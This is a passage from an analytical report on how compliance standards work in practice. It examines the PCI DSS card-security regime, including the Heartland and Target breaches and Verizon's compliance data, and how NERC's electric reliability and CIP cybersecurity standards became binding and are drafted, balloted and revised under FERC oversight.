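The researchers then ran a tool limited to 17 checks that would not disrupt a live site on 1,203 real online shops. Of these, 86 percent had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification. The researchers assumed that most of the shops had passed a scan, because acquirers require one, but did not confirm it. One flaw also accounts for much of the total, since 63 percent of the shops loaded scripts from other companies without checking that nobody had altered them. More glaring faults were less common.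 Fourteen percent did not force visitors onto an encrypted connection, and 5 percent exposed a database to the internet.

The council passed the results to the companies that run its tests for scanning vendors. It said it was already trying to stop vendors from learning the tests, partly by changing them. The scanners may well be better now than in 2019.

### Heartland and Target

Heartland Payment Systems, a processor that handled more than 4 billion transactions a year for over 250,000 clients, was checked by assessors as well as scans. *Heartland Payment Systems* (Cheney, 2010), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, summarises a 2009 workshop at which the company's chairman, Robert Carr, described the breach. In late 2007, intruders entered Heartland's corporate network through an SQL injection flaw in web form code written eight years earlier. They spent almost six months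 trying to reach the separate network that processed payments, then installed software there that copied card data in transit.

Heartland passed a compliance audit in April 2008, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild's note *Heartland Reestablishes PCI Compliance* (2009). By Carr's dates, the intruders were already inside the corporate network. Carr said that assessors had certified Heartland several times while the flaw was there. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but even the forensic investigator, which knew that a theft had occurred, took six weeks to find the cause. Carr thought that assessors might have spotted the flaw if they had shared what they knew about recent attacks, and that commercial rivalry and client confidentiality had discouraged them from sharing it. He also urged companies to give auditors a wide scope, because Heartland's intruders had got in through a network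 that didn't process payments.

Visa took Heartland off its public list of compliant service providers. *Visa puts Heartland on probation over breach but what about RBS WorldPay* (2009), a DataBreaches.net post, quotes the announcement, which let Heartland keep processing cards under closer supervision. Removal from the list was embarrassing, but expelling the processor would have cut off a quarter of a million businesses, most of which had done nothing wrong. Heartland was back on the list in May 2009 and later agreed to pay Visa issuers up to $60 million.

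Target had been certified much more recently when it was breached. Digital Transactions, a trade publication, reported that Target's chief financial officer, John Mulligan, told the Senate that in September 2013 its systems "were certified as compliant". In November and December thieves stole about 40 million card numbers. The Congressional Research Service's *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches* puts the costs Target had reported by the time of writing at $248 million.

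Senate staff reconstructed the attack in the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). Target had given network access to a small heating and air-conditioning contractor in Pennsylvania, whose weak security let the attackers in, according to a passage quoted by Bizety, a technology site. Target then failed to respond to several automated warnings, as IBTimes UK's *US Senate report Target missed warning signs leading data theft* noted. An annual assessment can confirm that a company has an alarm system and a procedure for responding to it, but can't ensure that someone acts on an alarm two months later.

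A retailer could also follow PCI DSS's encryption rules and still have readable card numbers passing through its tills. Troy Leach, the council's chief technology officer, explained in an article that circulated on the BreachExchange mailing list that merchants had to encrypt card data in storage and on public networks, but not at the till or on their internal networks. He would not comment on how thieves had got at Target's data.

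### The networks' reply

After the Heartland breach, Visa maintained that no company had been compliant at the time it was breached. *Visa Security Summit opens with no sympathy for Heartland*, another DataBreaches.net post, reports that Visa repeated this and described certification as only the first step. The claim matters financially because an earlier certificate did not protect a company from Visa's fines.

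This makes some sense, because an assessor visits for a limited time and examines a sample of systems. Digital Transactions quotes Verizon as saying in 2015 that passing proves only that a company could demonstrate compliance at that moment for the systems checked. The next day someone may open a firewall port or forget to install an update, and the certificate will be out of date.

The reply that a firm fell out of compliance after its audit doesn't fit Heartland very well, however, because Heartland's flaw had been there through several audits. Either the flaw violated the standard and the assessors missed it, or it was outside what the standard required them to examine. The first would be a failure of checking, and the second a failure of the standard or its scope.

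The claim is also nearly impossible to refute. Few large organisations have every control in place every day, so an investigator who looks hard enough after a breach will usually find something missing. Verizon's checks in 2023 found at least one control missing at six firms in seven. If compliance gave no protection and thieves picked their victims at random from that group, six in seven victims would still have been non-compliant. Finding a violation at a breached company is therefore little evidence that compliance works, unless the violation helped the thieves. A fair test would examine similar companies that had not been breached just as thoroughly, and count how often they had the same violations.

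*Three processors breached all claim to have been compliant* (2009) reports that DataBreaches.net asked the council in February 2009 whether a company could ever count as compliant if its firewall failed to protect card data. By late March, the site had received only an automatic reply.

### How many firms comply

Verizon's reports are the main source on compliance over time. Very few firms complied in full in the early years. eWeek's *PCI DSS Compliance Is Low but Shows Improvement* (2014) gives Verizon's figure for 2013 as 11.1 percent, up 3.6 points from 2012. The rate was about 20 percent in 2014, then rose sharply before falling again.

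| Year | Firms with every control in place | Average share of controls missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

These results come from interim checks, which take place some months before the annual assessment. Nearly all the firms had passed a previous assessment, so the 2022 figure means that two thirds of them had let at least one control lapse, not that two thirds lacked a certificate. The lapses were often small, since the average firm in 2022 had almost 97 percent of its controls in place.

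The samples are also small. Judging by Verizon's percentages, the two headline rates appear to be 11 of about 34 firms in 2022 and 9 of about 63 in 2023. The firms came from Verizon's own assessment data, so they were not a random sample. Even if the 34 firms had been chosen at random, the true 2022 rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 19 to 49 percent. Verizon attributes part of the recent decline to the pandemic, which reduced the number of reports it could use, and part of the 2023 drop to the move to a new version of the standard. The requirement to test security regularly has had the lowest compliance in every year of the series from 2014, and only 47.6 percent of firms fully met it in 2023.

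Park and Hastings base their argument on the 2022 figure. In a comparison that first appeared in December 2025, they give PCI DSS a success rate of 32 percent, compared with 92 percent for HIPAA (the American health privacy law), 87 percent for the GDPR (the European privacy law) and 70 percent for NIS2 (a European directive on network security). They attribute the low PCI DSS rate to weak enforcement.

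The four rates measure different things. For HIPAA, Park and Hastings divided the 22 penalties issued in 2022 by an estimated 2.5 to 3 million organisations, multiplied the result by 10,000 and subtracted it from one. They calculated the GDPR rate the same way. A regulator that never punished anyone would score 100 percent under this formula, so it is a poor way to show that enforcement works. The multiplier is also arbitrary. If it were 100,000, HIPAA would score between 12 and 27 percent and the GDPR would score below zero. The NIS2 rate is a forecast of the share of the 27 EU governments, not companies, that would have written the directive into national law by the end of 2025.

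Park and Hastings also cite a survey that comes closer to measuring compliance. It found that in 2019, more than a year after the GDPR took effect, only 42 percent of organisations could answer people's requests for their own data within the one-month limit. That rate is much nearer to Verizon's figures for PCI DSS, despite the GDPR's large fines.

Weak enforcement also can't easily explain the changes in Verizon's series. The networks relied on acquirers throughout, yet the compliance rate rose from under 8 percent in 2012 to 55 percent in 2016, then fell to 28 percent in 2019. Weak enforcement might still keep the rate low overall. The better evidence for that is that acquirers don't want to lose merchants, and scanning companies pass shops despite faults they have already found. Besides the independent monitor, Park and Hastings recommend publishing who complies rather than raising fines.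 Both proposals make sense, even though the comparison behind them is unsound.

### What version 4 changed

Version 4.0 of the standard replaced version 3.2.1 at the end of March 2024. Verizon (2023) counted 64 new requirements and called it the largest change since 2004. Version 4.0.1, which clarified the wording without adding requirements, became the only current version at the end of 2024. Firms had until 31 March 2025 to meet most of the new requirements. Verizon's published rates stop at 2023, before these changes took effect, so they cannot show whether the changes have helped.

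Several of the new rules address weaknesses described above. Many online thieves now alter the scripts on a shop's payment page to copy card numbers as customers type them. Encrypting the shop's database does not stop this. Merchants now have to list and authorise every script on their payment pages, make sure nobody has tampered with it and watch for unexpected changes. This is a big job. The security company Source Defense, whose analysis appears in Verizon's 2024 report, found 51,968 scripts on the payment pages of about 7,000 websites.

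Public web applications also need an automated tool that detects and blocks attacks, including SQL injection. Before April 2025 a firm could choose a yearly review of the application instead. Such a tool might have stopped Heartland's intruders at the web form if the form had been in scope. The rules still apply to each company separately. *The 3DS Oracle* (2026) describes how every company in a payment chain can hold a current certificate while their combined systems leave cardholders exposed.

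Version 4 also introduced the *customized approach*, which lets a firm meet many of the requirements in its own way if it achieves the objective that the standard sets for each one. For example, a company whose staff log in with hardware keys could try to show that guessing attacks cannot succeed, without following the rules on password length. The firm has to document the control, analyse the risks and test that the control works. A firm needs a legitimate technical or business reason to use the older kind of substitute, a *compensating control*, but not to use the customized approach. About a quarter of the firms in Verizon's 2023 sample used compensating controls.

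The customized approach requires an assessor, so merchants that rely on the questionnaire can't use it. The assessor has to devise the tests for each customized control as well as judge the results, because the standard's own test procedures don't fit. This is a sensible way to accommodate good security that the council didn't anticipate, but it also gives more discretion to a firm that the merchant has chosen and is paying.

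## How NERC's voluntary rules became federal law

Card networks can bind merchants by contract because merchants need to take cards, but the electricity industry had no similar leverage over its members. Its reliability rules were voluntary for about four decades, and utilities followed them mainly because their neighbours expected them to. They became binding in June 2007, under a law that Congress passed two years after the worst blackout in North American history. The industry had drafted most of that law's text in the 1990s.

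### Four decades of peer pressure

A failure on one utility's grid can spread to its neighbours through the lines that connect them. When a transmission line fails, the power it carried shifts at once to the remaining lines. If that overloads them, they shut down too and strain the rest further, which engineers call a *cascading failure*.

In 1962 a group of utilities set up an informal committee to write voluntary operating guides. On 9 November 1965 a blackout cut power to 30 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario. A bill introduced in 1967 would have created a national council on power coordination. Congress didn't pass it, but according to NERC's *Milestones*, the organisation's own chronology, the proposal prompted the industry to form a council itself. The Federal Power Commission, FERC's predecessor, also recommended forming a council. On 1 June 1968 the utilities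 founded the National Electric Reliability Council, the original NERC, with nine regional organisations under it.

The council could not punish anyone. It relied entirely on peer pressure and mutual self-interest, according to *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025), written by FERC lawyers in a personal capacity. Utilities had good reason to want their neighbours to follow the rules, but could not force them to.

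A blackout in New York City in July 1977 led to the first federal legislation on reliability, which allowed the government to propose voluntary standards, though it never did. In 1987 NERC rewrote its operating guides to separate requirements ("shall do this") from guidelines ("should do this"), although a utility could ignore either without penalty. Its board declared in 1992 that compliance should be mandatory, and in 1993 NERC published a plan that included a process for dealing with violations, but it still had no authority to carry the plan out.

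### What competition changed

Peer pressure had worked best among utilities that didn't compete for the same customers. In the 1990s, new policies opened transmission lines to rival sellers of electricity, and utilities increasingly had to compete. Keeping a power station idle in case another one fails costs money, so a company that skimped on reserves could now undersell one that didn't. Companies also had more reason to distrust rules their competitors had written.

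In 1996, after two major blackouts in the western United States, some utilities in the Western Systems Coordinating Council, one of NERC's regional organisations, signed agreements to pay fines if they broke certain reliability standards. This was closer to the card networks' method, but signing was voluntary, so the agreements did not bind utilities that chose to stay out.

Two groups then studied the problem nationwide. The Department of Energy convened a task force in January 1997 with members from every major part of the industry, and NERC appointed an independent panel, which reported that December. Both concluded that the rules had to be mandatory because the market was becoming more competitive. They wanted an independent, self-regulating body to write and enforce the rules, which they thought would take an act of Congress. The task force's final report in September 1998 made 28 recommendations,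 15 of them about turning NERC into such a body.

NERC borrowed much of the design from the securities industry. Stock exchanges such as the New York Stock Exchange write rules for their members and discipline those who break them, while a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises. For the grid, people with technical knowledge would write the standards, and FERC would make sure the process was fair and served the public interest. The design also appealed to the industry because it would keep control of most of the drafting.

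NERC reorganised itself before Congress acted. First and Faugust report that its board set up a committee on the subject in August 1997. Within about a year, NERC had a new mission, a plan for an independent board, a process for drafting standards and a compliance programme, although it still could not make anyone comply.

### The text that Congress did not pass

In the late 1990s NERC led the drafting of a law that would give its standards legal force. The hardest arguments were about how regional organisations would carry out the rules and how to divide authority between the states and the federal government. NERC, the companies involved and the Department of Energy merged several drafts into one, and NERC's board approved it on 1 February 1999.

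The text had unusually wide support. Its backers included associations of investor-owned utilities, publicly owned utilities, rural cooperatives, independent power producers and large industrial customers, and also the Canadian utilities' association and the energy company Enron. Many of these groups had opposing commercial interests, but all depended on the same grid.

Several bills in Congress adopted NERC's language, but none became law. The Clinton administration largely accepted it in S. 1047, which Senator Murkowski introduced. Senator Thomas included it in S. 516, and Representatives Largent and Markey included it in H.R. 2050.

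These bills covered much more than reliability because they were meant to restructure the electricity industry. Their reliability provisions could fail because of disagreements about other subjects, although First and Faugust don't say why each bill failed. Ontario didn't need Congress to act, and it made NERC's operating policies and planning standards mandatory within the province on 1 May 2002.

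### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003 more than 50 million people lost power in eight American states and parts of Canada. First and Faugust put the economic losses at about $10 billion, citing New York's grid operator. Ontario lost power even though its utilities had been under binding rules for 15 months. Its grid was connected to American ones where the same rules were still voluntary.

NERC's president, Michehl Gent, said the explanation was either that somebody had broken the rules or that the industry didn't "have the right rules in place", according to *Reliability Standards Fail Test And Investigators Ask Why*, a report in the engineering trade magazine ENR.

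Investigators for a joint American and Canadian task force found that companies' violations of NERC's standards had contributed directly to the blackout. Gent's other explanation also had some support, since the task force recommended improving the existing standards and developing new ones. But the most important of its 46 recommendations, published in April 2004, was that the US government should make reliability standards mandatory and enforceable.

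Investigators had connected the violations to the blackout, so the finding was stronger evidence for enforcement than a violation discovered after a card theft often is. It made it very hard to argue that peer pressure was enough, though it did not prove that fines would have prevented the blackout. A penalty may do little, for example, to prevent an honest mistake in a control room.

The Energy Policy Act became law on 8 August 2005 and added Section 215 to the Federal Power Act. According to First and Faugust, Congress used NERC's consensus text "almost verbatim".

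They credit the 2003 blackout with creating the political momentum to pass the legislation. That seems right, but earlier blackouts had produced much weaker results. After the 1965 blackout, the industry formed a voluntary council. After the 1977 blackout, the government gained a power it never used, and after the 1996 blackouts, a few western utilities voluntarily agreed to face fines. By 2003, a finished draft had broad industry support, and an organisation had already restructured itself to do the job the draft described. But the draft had been available for more than four years without becoming law, so preparation alone had not been enough either.

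One success isn't enough to tell how much each factor mattered. The 2003 blackout was also far larger than its predecessors, and Congress might well have acted without a draft already written, but it might then have told FERC to write the standards itself. Under the industry's text, NERC drafts the standards, and FERC can approve them, send them back or order NERC to address a particular subject. By preparing early, the industry influenced the form its regulation took as well as how likely it was.

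### What Section 215 requires of the certified body

Section 215 of the Federal Power Act requires all users, owners and operators of the bulk power system to comply with the reliability standards that FERC approves. It allows FERC to certify one body, the Electric Reliability Organization, to write and enforce them. The law doesn't name NERC, and anyone could apply for certification.

Congress gave FERC 180 days to write the rules for applicants. FERC issued them, including the criteria for certification, as Order No. 672 on 3 February 2006, one day before the deadline. NERC was the only applicant, and it applied on 4 April, the last day for applications. FERC certified NERC on 20 July in the *Order Certifying North American Electric Reliability Corporation as the Electric Reliability Organization* (2006).

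An applicant had to show that it could develop and enforce standards that would keep the bulk power system adequately reliable. Its own rules also had to meet several tests, of which the hardest concerned independence. It had to be independent of the companies that use, own and operate the system, yet give those companies and other interested parties fair representation in choosing its directors. Its committees also had to make decisions in a balanced way.

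NERC's solution was to elect its board in two stages. Membership is free and open to anyone with an interest in the reliable operation of the system. Each member belongs to one of 12 sectors, which elect representatives to a committee, and the committee elects an independent board. The board approves standards and oversees the staff. Industry members therefore help choose the directors but don't sit on the board. A director who wants re-election may still hesitate to oppose them, but the board is much more independent than the PCI council, which the card brands run themselves.

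The law also requires the body to give reasonable notice, allow public comment, work openly and balance the different interests when it develops standards. Its enforcement procedures must be impartial, and it can impose a penalty only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The company can then ask FERC to review the penalty, a right the restaurant Cisero's did not have against Visa and Mastercard.

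Section 215 requires the body to divide its charges equitably among end users of electricity. NERC proposed to collect the money from the companies that supply those users, in proportion to the energy their customers use. Regional organisations send out the bills, and FERC approves the annual budget. A utility can't avoid these charges by resigning from NERC, so NERC has less reason than a voluntary association to worry that strict treatment will drive members away.

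Finally, the body must seek recognition in Canada and Mexico, because the grid crosses both borders. By the end of 2006, NERC had signed agreements with Ontario, Quebec, Nova Scotia and Canada's national energy regulator.

Under the 2005 act, neither NERC, as the certified body, nor its regional organisations are part of the US government. FERC nevertheless has to approve any change to NERC's rules. It also attached conditions to the certification, including a 90-day deadline for NERC to file a list of revisions and clarifications. FERC was concerned that NERC and its regional organisations lacked uniform protections for accused companies, and it told them to address this in the agreements under which the regions would enforce the standards. The aluminium company Alcoa challenged FERC's orders, but a federal appeals court upheld them in 2009.

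### From guidelines to enforceable standards

NERC also needed rules it could enforce. Fines are fair only if the rules make clear what counts as a violation, and much of NERC's material consisted of policies and guides from its voluntary years. NERC began to address this in November 2004, before Congress acted, by turning its operating policies, planning standards and compliance requirements into 90 measurable standards, known as *Version 0*. Its board adopted them in February 2005, and they took effect on 1 April. Compliance was still voluntary, but NERC described it as good utility practice.

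So when Section 215 became law that August, NERC already had a set of standards the industry had accepted. In April 2006 it submitted 102 standards to FERC with its application, the 90 from Version 0 and 12 newer ones. By the end of August the number had risen to 107.

Each of these standards still needed FERC's approval to become binding after certification, and the law allows approval only if a standard is just, reasonable, in the public interest and not unduly discriminatory. FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, but not to its opinion on how a standard would affect competition. This limits the risk that established companies will use a safety rule to keep out new ones.

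On 16 March 2007, in Order No. 693, FERC approved 83 of the 107 standards and asked companies to continue following the others voluntarily. In April it approved agreements that passed day-to-day monitoring and enforcement to eight regional organisations, whose territories were largely those of the old voluntary councils. The 83 standards became enforceable on 18 June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day.

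Less than two years had passed since the act became law. A new agency with no standards, staff or regional organisations would probably have taken much longer.

### The first binding cybersecurity standards

The cybersecurity rules took a shorter path to becoming law. For many years the computers that controlled the grid had no connection to outside networks, which limited what a distant attacker could do. That protection weakened as companies linked the computers to their office systems and to outside networks. In August 2003, the month of the blackout, NERC approved Urgent Action 1200, the electricity industry's first comprehensive cybersecurity standard. It was voluntary, and companies certified the security of their own control centres.

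The blackout investigation added to the pressure, because 13 of the task force's 46 recommendations concerned cybersecurity. Their subjects included access to sensitive equipment, background checks on employees and the detection of intruders. Congress included cybersecurity protection in Section 215's definition of a reliability standard, so NERC could later add binding security rules without another act of Congress.

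Eight Critical Infrastructure Protection standards replaced Urgent Action 1200 on 1 June 2006, and NERC submitted them to FERC that August. They remained voluntary until FERC approved them. The summary below follows FERC's 2007 proposal to approve the standards, *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Critical Infrastructure Protection*.

| Standard | What a company had to do |
|---|---|
| CIP-002 | Identify its critical assets, and the critical computers and networks among them, by assessing the risks |
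| CIP-003 | Set up management controls to protect those computers and networks |
| CIP-004 | Verify the identity of people with access, check their criminal records and train staff |
| CIP-005 | Establish an electronic boundary around the critical systems and protect its entry points |
| CIP-006 | Keep everything inside that boundary within a physically secure area |
| CIP-007 | Define procedures for securing all the systems inside the boundary, including the less critical ones |
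| CIP-008 | Classify, respond to and report security incidents |
| CIP-009 | Prepare plans for recovery |

The first standard determined how much work the others required. Each company chose its own method for identifying critical systems, and it could reduce its work by identifying fewer of them. Merchants have a similar incentive when they decide which of their computers fall under PCI DSS.

FERC wanted the standards to be specific enough to enforce but not so specific that they imposed one solution on very different systems. It thought the eight standards were the most thorough attempt yet to address the grid's cybersecurity, but it had a long list of concerns. Its staff published a preliminary assessment in December 2006, and FERC issued its formal proposal in July 2007. On 18 January 2008 FERC issued Order No. 706, which approved all eight standards and directed NERC to make significant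 changes to them.

The order took effect on 7 April 2008, according to GAO's *Department of Energy, Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, a notice to Congress from its audit office. Less than five years had passed since NERC's first voluntary cybersecurity standard. The operating rules had taken almost four decades to become binding, but by 2006 the law and the certified body were already in place, so the cybersecurity standards could become binding without a cyberattack first causing a blackout. Because many companies needed to pay for security upgrades, NERC's plan phased in full compliance over three years.

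## How NERC standards are written, voted on and corrected

The companies that must follow NERC's standards also vote on them. FERC decides whether each standard becomes binding, but it cannot write or amend the text. This arrangement leaves the details to people who run power grids. It has also led to long delays, and to a dispute in 2010 over whether companies could vote down changes that FERC had ordered.

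### From request to ballot

Work on a standard starts with a *standard authorization request*, which describes the problem and sets the project's scope. NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026), a set of board papers, includes the history of a project on *inverter-based resources*, such as solar farms and batteries, which connect to the grid through power electronics. NERC's reporting thresholds suited large conventional power stations, and several widespread losses of solar power had shown that the rules did not require anyone to report such events. NERC published a report on one of these losses in November 2020. In May 2023, its Standards Committee, which manages drafting, started the project to revise the reporting standard, EOP-004.

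A drafting team of mostly industry experts writes the text. NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025), a paper by a task force looking for ways to speed up the procedure, describes the steps that follow. The first public comment period lasts at least 45 days. During the first 30, companies and other interested parties sign up to vote, and they vote in the last 10. The standard passes if at least 75 percent of those who signed up respond and a two-thirds weighted majority approves.

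Each vote belongs to one of ten segments, such as transmission owners, generators, large customers or government bodies. NERC calculates the share of yes votes in each segment and averages the shares, so that a segment with many voters can't outvote the others by numbers alone. Suppose only two segments took part, and 60 of 80 transmission owners and 5 of 10 large customers voted yes. The shares would be 75 and 50 percent, which average 62.5 percent, so the standard would fail even though 72 percent of the voters supported it. A segment with fewer than ten voters carries less weight, and a no vote counts only if the voter explains it in a comment.

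The weighting protects small groups only if their members vote. Four of the ten segments have never reached full weight, and NERC describes the two segments for electricity customers as chronically short of members. A large utility that owns power lines, runs power stations and serves customers can vote in a segment for each role. Some people NERC surveyed complained that such companies can dominate the ballot. Others wanted to keep voting by segment because it gives every kind of stakeholder a voice.

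If a draft fails, the team usually revises it and holds another comment period and ballot. Even a rule about reporting events can take years. The revised EOP-004 won only 32 percent on its first ballot in September 2023. The team changed it, asked for informal comments in early 2024, then changed it again and held a second ballot. The standard was on the NERC board's agenda for adoption in June 2026, three years after the project began and more than five after the report that prompted it.

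Once a draft has enough support and the team plans no more substantive changes, NERC normally holds a final ballot in which members can change their earlier votes. If the board then adopts the standard, NERC submits it to FERC. Companies must comply from a date set in an implementation plan, and that date can be years after FERC approves the standard.

### What FERC can do with the text

A rule that needs the votes of the companies it binds is likely to resemble what most of them already do. In 2006, in the order that set out how it would use its new powers, FERC warned NERC against standards that reflected the "lowest common denominator", meaning a compromise based on the least effective practice in North America. First and Faugust explain that a standard had to protect the grid adequately but didn't have to represent the best practice available. FERC would consider the cost of compliance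 but would not let it reduce standards to the lowest level.

FERC has narrowly interpreted its duty to give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise. It expects NERC to justify each standard and does not presume that a standard is sound because NERC's experts produced it. FERC said in 2010 that if NERC doesn't explain its technical reasoning, there is "nothing in the record for the Commission to give due weight to".

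Sending a standard back, known as a *remand*, is a clumsy way to correct it because FERC has to return the whole proposal even if it disapproves of only one part. NERC once proposed to delete two requirements from a standard on the rated capacity of equipment. FERC agreed with only one of the deletions, so in 2020 it had to remand the entire proposal. By 2025, FERC had remanded only three standards, three official interpretations and one definition, according to First and Faugust.

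FERC has relied much more on the *directive*, an order requiring NERC to write or change a standard to address a specific matter. FERC can set a deadline, but it leaves the wording to NERC, which can propose a different solution if it shows that this would work at least as well.

FERC often approves a standard and directs NERC to change it in the same order. When it first did so in 2007, a commenter objected that the law contained no option to "approve but modify". FERC replied that it was taking two separate actions, each of which the law allowed. This approach requires companies to follow the imperfect version while NERC works on a better one, whereas if FERC remanded the standard, the new text would not be binding.

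The number of directives grew quickly. In that 2007 order FERC approved 83 of NERC's first 107 standards but issued more than 330 directives to change 56 of them. In 2008 it approved the first eight CIP standards and ordered 106 changes to them. First and Faugust cite NERC's count that FERC issued 819 directives in 76 orders between January 2007 and March 2016, and that NERC had dealt with 773 of them.

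The first versions of the CIP standards referred to "reasonable business judgment" and allowed exceptions where a company accepted a risk. A company that could excuse itself from a rule because compliance seemed like poor business was under little more obligation than when the rule was voluntary. FERC (2008), in a statement to the White House budget office, said that NERC had to remove both provisions. NERC also had to set conditions for claiming that a requirement was technically infeasible, and to arrange for outsiders to review each company's list of critical assets.

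### The 2010 dispute over ballots

By 2010 both the companies and FERC were unhappy. The companies said they couldn't keep up with so many projects, which took experts away from their ordinary jobs. They also argued that FERC's detailed instructions failed to give NERC's expertise due weight and weakened it as an independent body. FERC complained that NERC was too slow. NERC had said in 2007 that it could develop most standards within 12 months and the more complicated ones within 15, but the average was 21.7 months. Three years after its certification, NERC had responded to only about 15 percent of the directives in the 2007 order.

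FERC also worried that companies could use the ballot to block its directives. It cited a project in which voters had rejected a change FERC had ordered, delaying the change indefinitely. In March 2010 FERC told NERC to change its rules to prevent this from happening again. NERC and several trade associations asked FERC to reconsider. According to First and Faugust, they argued that FERC was trying to dictate the content of standards, which Congress had left to NERC, and undermining the open process the law required.

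FERC refused, saying that NERC had to respond to a directive but could choose how. A company that thought a directive was wrong could ask FERC to reconsider and then go to court, but once the directive was final, NERC had to comply.

FERC had the better argument about the veto, because its power to order a standard would mean little if the companies it would bind could vote the standard down. The industry's worry about content was also reasonable, because a detailed directive with a tight deadline may leave the drafters little to decide. The option to propose an equivalent solution reduces this problem, but only if NERC has time to develop one and can persuade FERC that it is as good.

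NERC responded with Section 321 of its Rules of Procedure, which FERC approved in 2011. If the normal process fails to produce a standard that answers a directive, NERC's board can take one of three steps:

- It can return the draft to the Standards Committee with instructions.
- It can hold a technical conference, followed by a ballot that needs only 60 percent to pass.
- It can tell the committee or NERC's managers to prepare a draft that complies with the directive.

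The board didn't use these powers for 13 years. FERC issued fewer directives after 2010, and NERC cleared most of the backlog. In 2012 FERC invited NERC to identify requirements that did little for reliability or duplicated others. In 2013 FERC approved the removal of 34 requirements and withdrew 41 of its own outstanding directives.

### The override in use

Rapid change on the grid led NERC to revise its rules again in 2023, and FERC approved the changes that November. They let the board order a new standard in extraordinary circumstances without a directive from FERC. Drafting teams could shorten comment periods after the first round, and could skip the final ballot if a draft had already won at least 85 percent approval. NERC also dropped its commitment to keep its process accredited by the American National Standards Institute, a private body that accredits standards-writing organisations,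 but kept most of the institute's balloting framework.

NERC staff found that these changes saved only a modest amount of time. The reformers had also wanted requests that technical committees had already reviewed to go through a shorter comment procedure. Stakeholders didn't support that, so NERC only clarified the Standards Committee's role in choosing between the short and long procedures. Contrary to the reformers' aim, more of the reviewed requests then went through the long procedure.

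NERC's board first invoked its Section 321 override in August 2024 (NERC, 2024). FERC had ordered standards to keep solar farms and other inverter-based resources connected during brief disturbances, and the first batch was due that November. One draft had failed several ballots because voters disagreed about exemptions for existing equipment that would be prohibitively expensive to upgrade. NERC held a technical conference in September, the drafters revised the text, and the new version passed a ballot. NERC submitted it to FERC on 4 November. The board never had to impose a text, though the threat of this probably helped.

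The second use, in January 2025, concerned a standard on preparing power stations for cold weather. NERC (2025) reported that the latest draft had won 44.54 percent, only about two points more than the previous draft, with FERC's deadline less than three months away. This time the board told the Standards Committee to prepare a draft that complied. It announced a 45-day public comment period and a special board meeting in March, with no further ballot.

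NERC set up the task force on its standards process a month later. The body eligible to vote had lost 15 percent of its members between 2017 and 2024, and the task force found that some people voted no because they hadn't read the draft. Mark Henry, chief engineer at the regional enforcement body Texas RE, wrote in *Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Task Force* that NERC had struggled in the past to keep up with cybersecurity. One option was to replace the open ballot with 22 representatives, two from each of 11 sectors, who would have to publish reasons for their votes.

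The board accepted the task force's final recommendations in February 2026. They include setting priorities among standards twice a year, according to Jessie Mitchell's *NERC’s MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation*. But the board could not put them into effect on its own, because changes to the manual that governs the standards process must go out for comment and then to a ballot. The existing voters therefore have a say in how much power they give up.

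### Two security standards, two speeds

The process can move quickly when FERC and NERC treat a threat as urgent. In 2014 FERC, on its own initiative, ordered NERC to write a standard on the physical security of critical grid facilities, and it approved the result, CIP-014-1, before the end of the year.

CIP-015, on monitoring inside computer networks, has taken much longer. Earlier CIP standards concentrated on stopping intruders at the electronic boundary around a company's critical systems. An intruder who got past it, or a supplier with permission to cross it, could then move from machine to machine with little risk of detection. For the more critical systems, CIP-015-1 requires companies to watch traffic inside the boundary for unusual activity, keep the relevant data and protect those data from tampering. The dates below come mainly from FERC's approval order, *Critical Infrastructure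 Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025). The compliance dates follow from the formula reported in Inside Privacy's *FERC Finalizes New Internal Network Security Monitoring Requirements for Bulk Electric Systems*.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 January 2023 | FERC orders NERC to write the standard (Order No. 887) |
| 24 June 2024 | NERC submits CIP-015-1 |
| 19 September 2024 | FERC proposes to approve it and order changes |
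| 26 June 2025 | FERC approves it and orders NERC to widen its scope (Order No. 907) |
| 2 September 2025 | The approval order takes effect |
| 1 September 2026 | NERC's deadline to submit the wider version |
| 1 October 2028 | Certain control centres must comply |
| 1 October 2030 | Other companies covered by the standard must comply |

The first companies therefore have to comply 68 months after FERC ordered the standard. NERC spent 17 of those months on drafting, voting and adoption, and FERC spent 12 on its review. Companies have the other 39 to prepare, though attackers can also use that time. A faster ballot would help, but most of the wait would remain. Some of the preparation time is hard to avoid, since companies must buy monitoring equipment, install it on networks that run the grid and find people who can interpret the alerts.

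The second round of drafting came from a misunderstanding about scope. In 2023 FERC asked for monitoring throughout the "CIP-networked environment" but didn't define the term. It gave the area inside the electronic boundary as an example, and NERC wrote the standard to cover only that area. FERC then said it had meant something broader, including systems outside the boundary that control or monitor access to the protected computers and buildings. An intruder who took over one of these systems could enter the protected network looking like a trusted user.

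NERC supported the wider scope when FERC proposed it, but trade associations representing much of the industry did not. They said companies lacked the money, equipment and staff to extend monitoring so soon, and more traffic would mean more false alarms. They also argued that an intruder could do less harm with a system that only records events than with one that opens doors or grants access, and they wanted a study before any new requirement. FERC ordered the extension anyway. Its security argument is strong, because a standard about intruders who have got past the boundary should cover the systems that let people through it. But FERC could have defined its term in 2023 without writing NERC's standard for it, which might well have saved a round of drafting.

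### The CIP orders of 2026

On 19 March 2026 FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved another large set of changes to the CIP standards, including 11 revised standards, four new definitions and 18 revised definitions. *Virtualization* means running several software-based computers on one physical machine. It is common in ordinary data centres, and FERC expected the changes to help grid companies use it securely.

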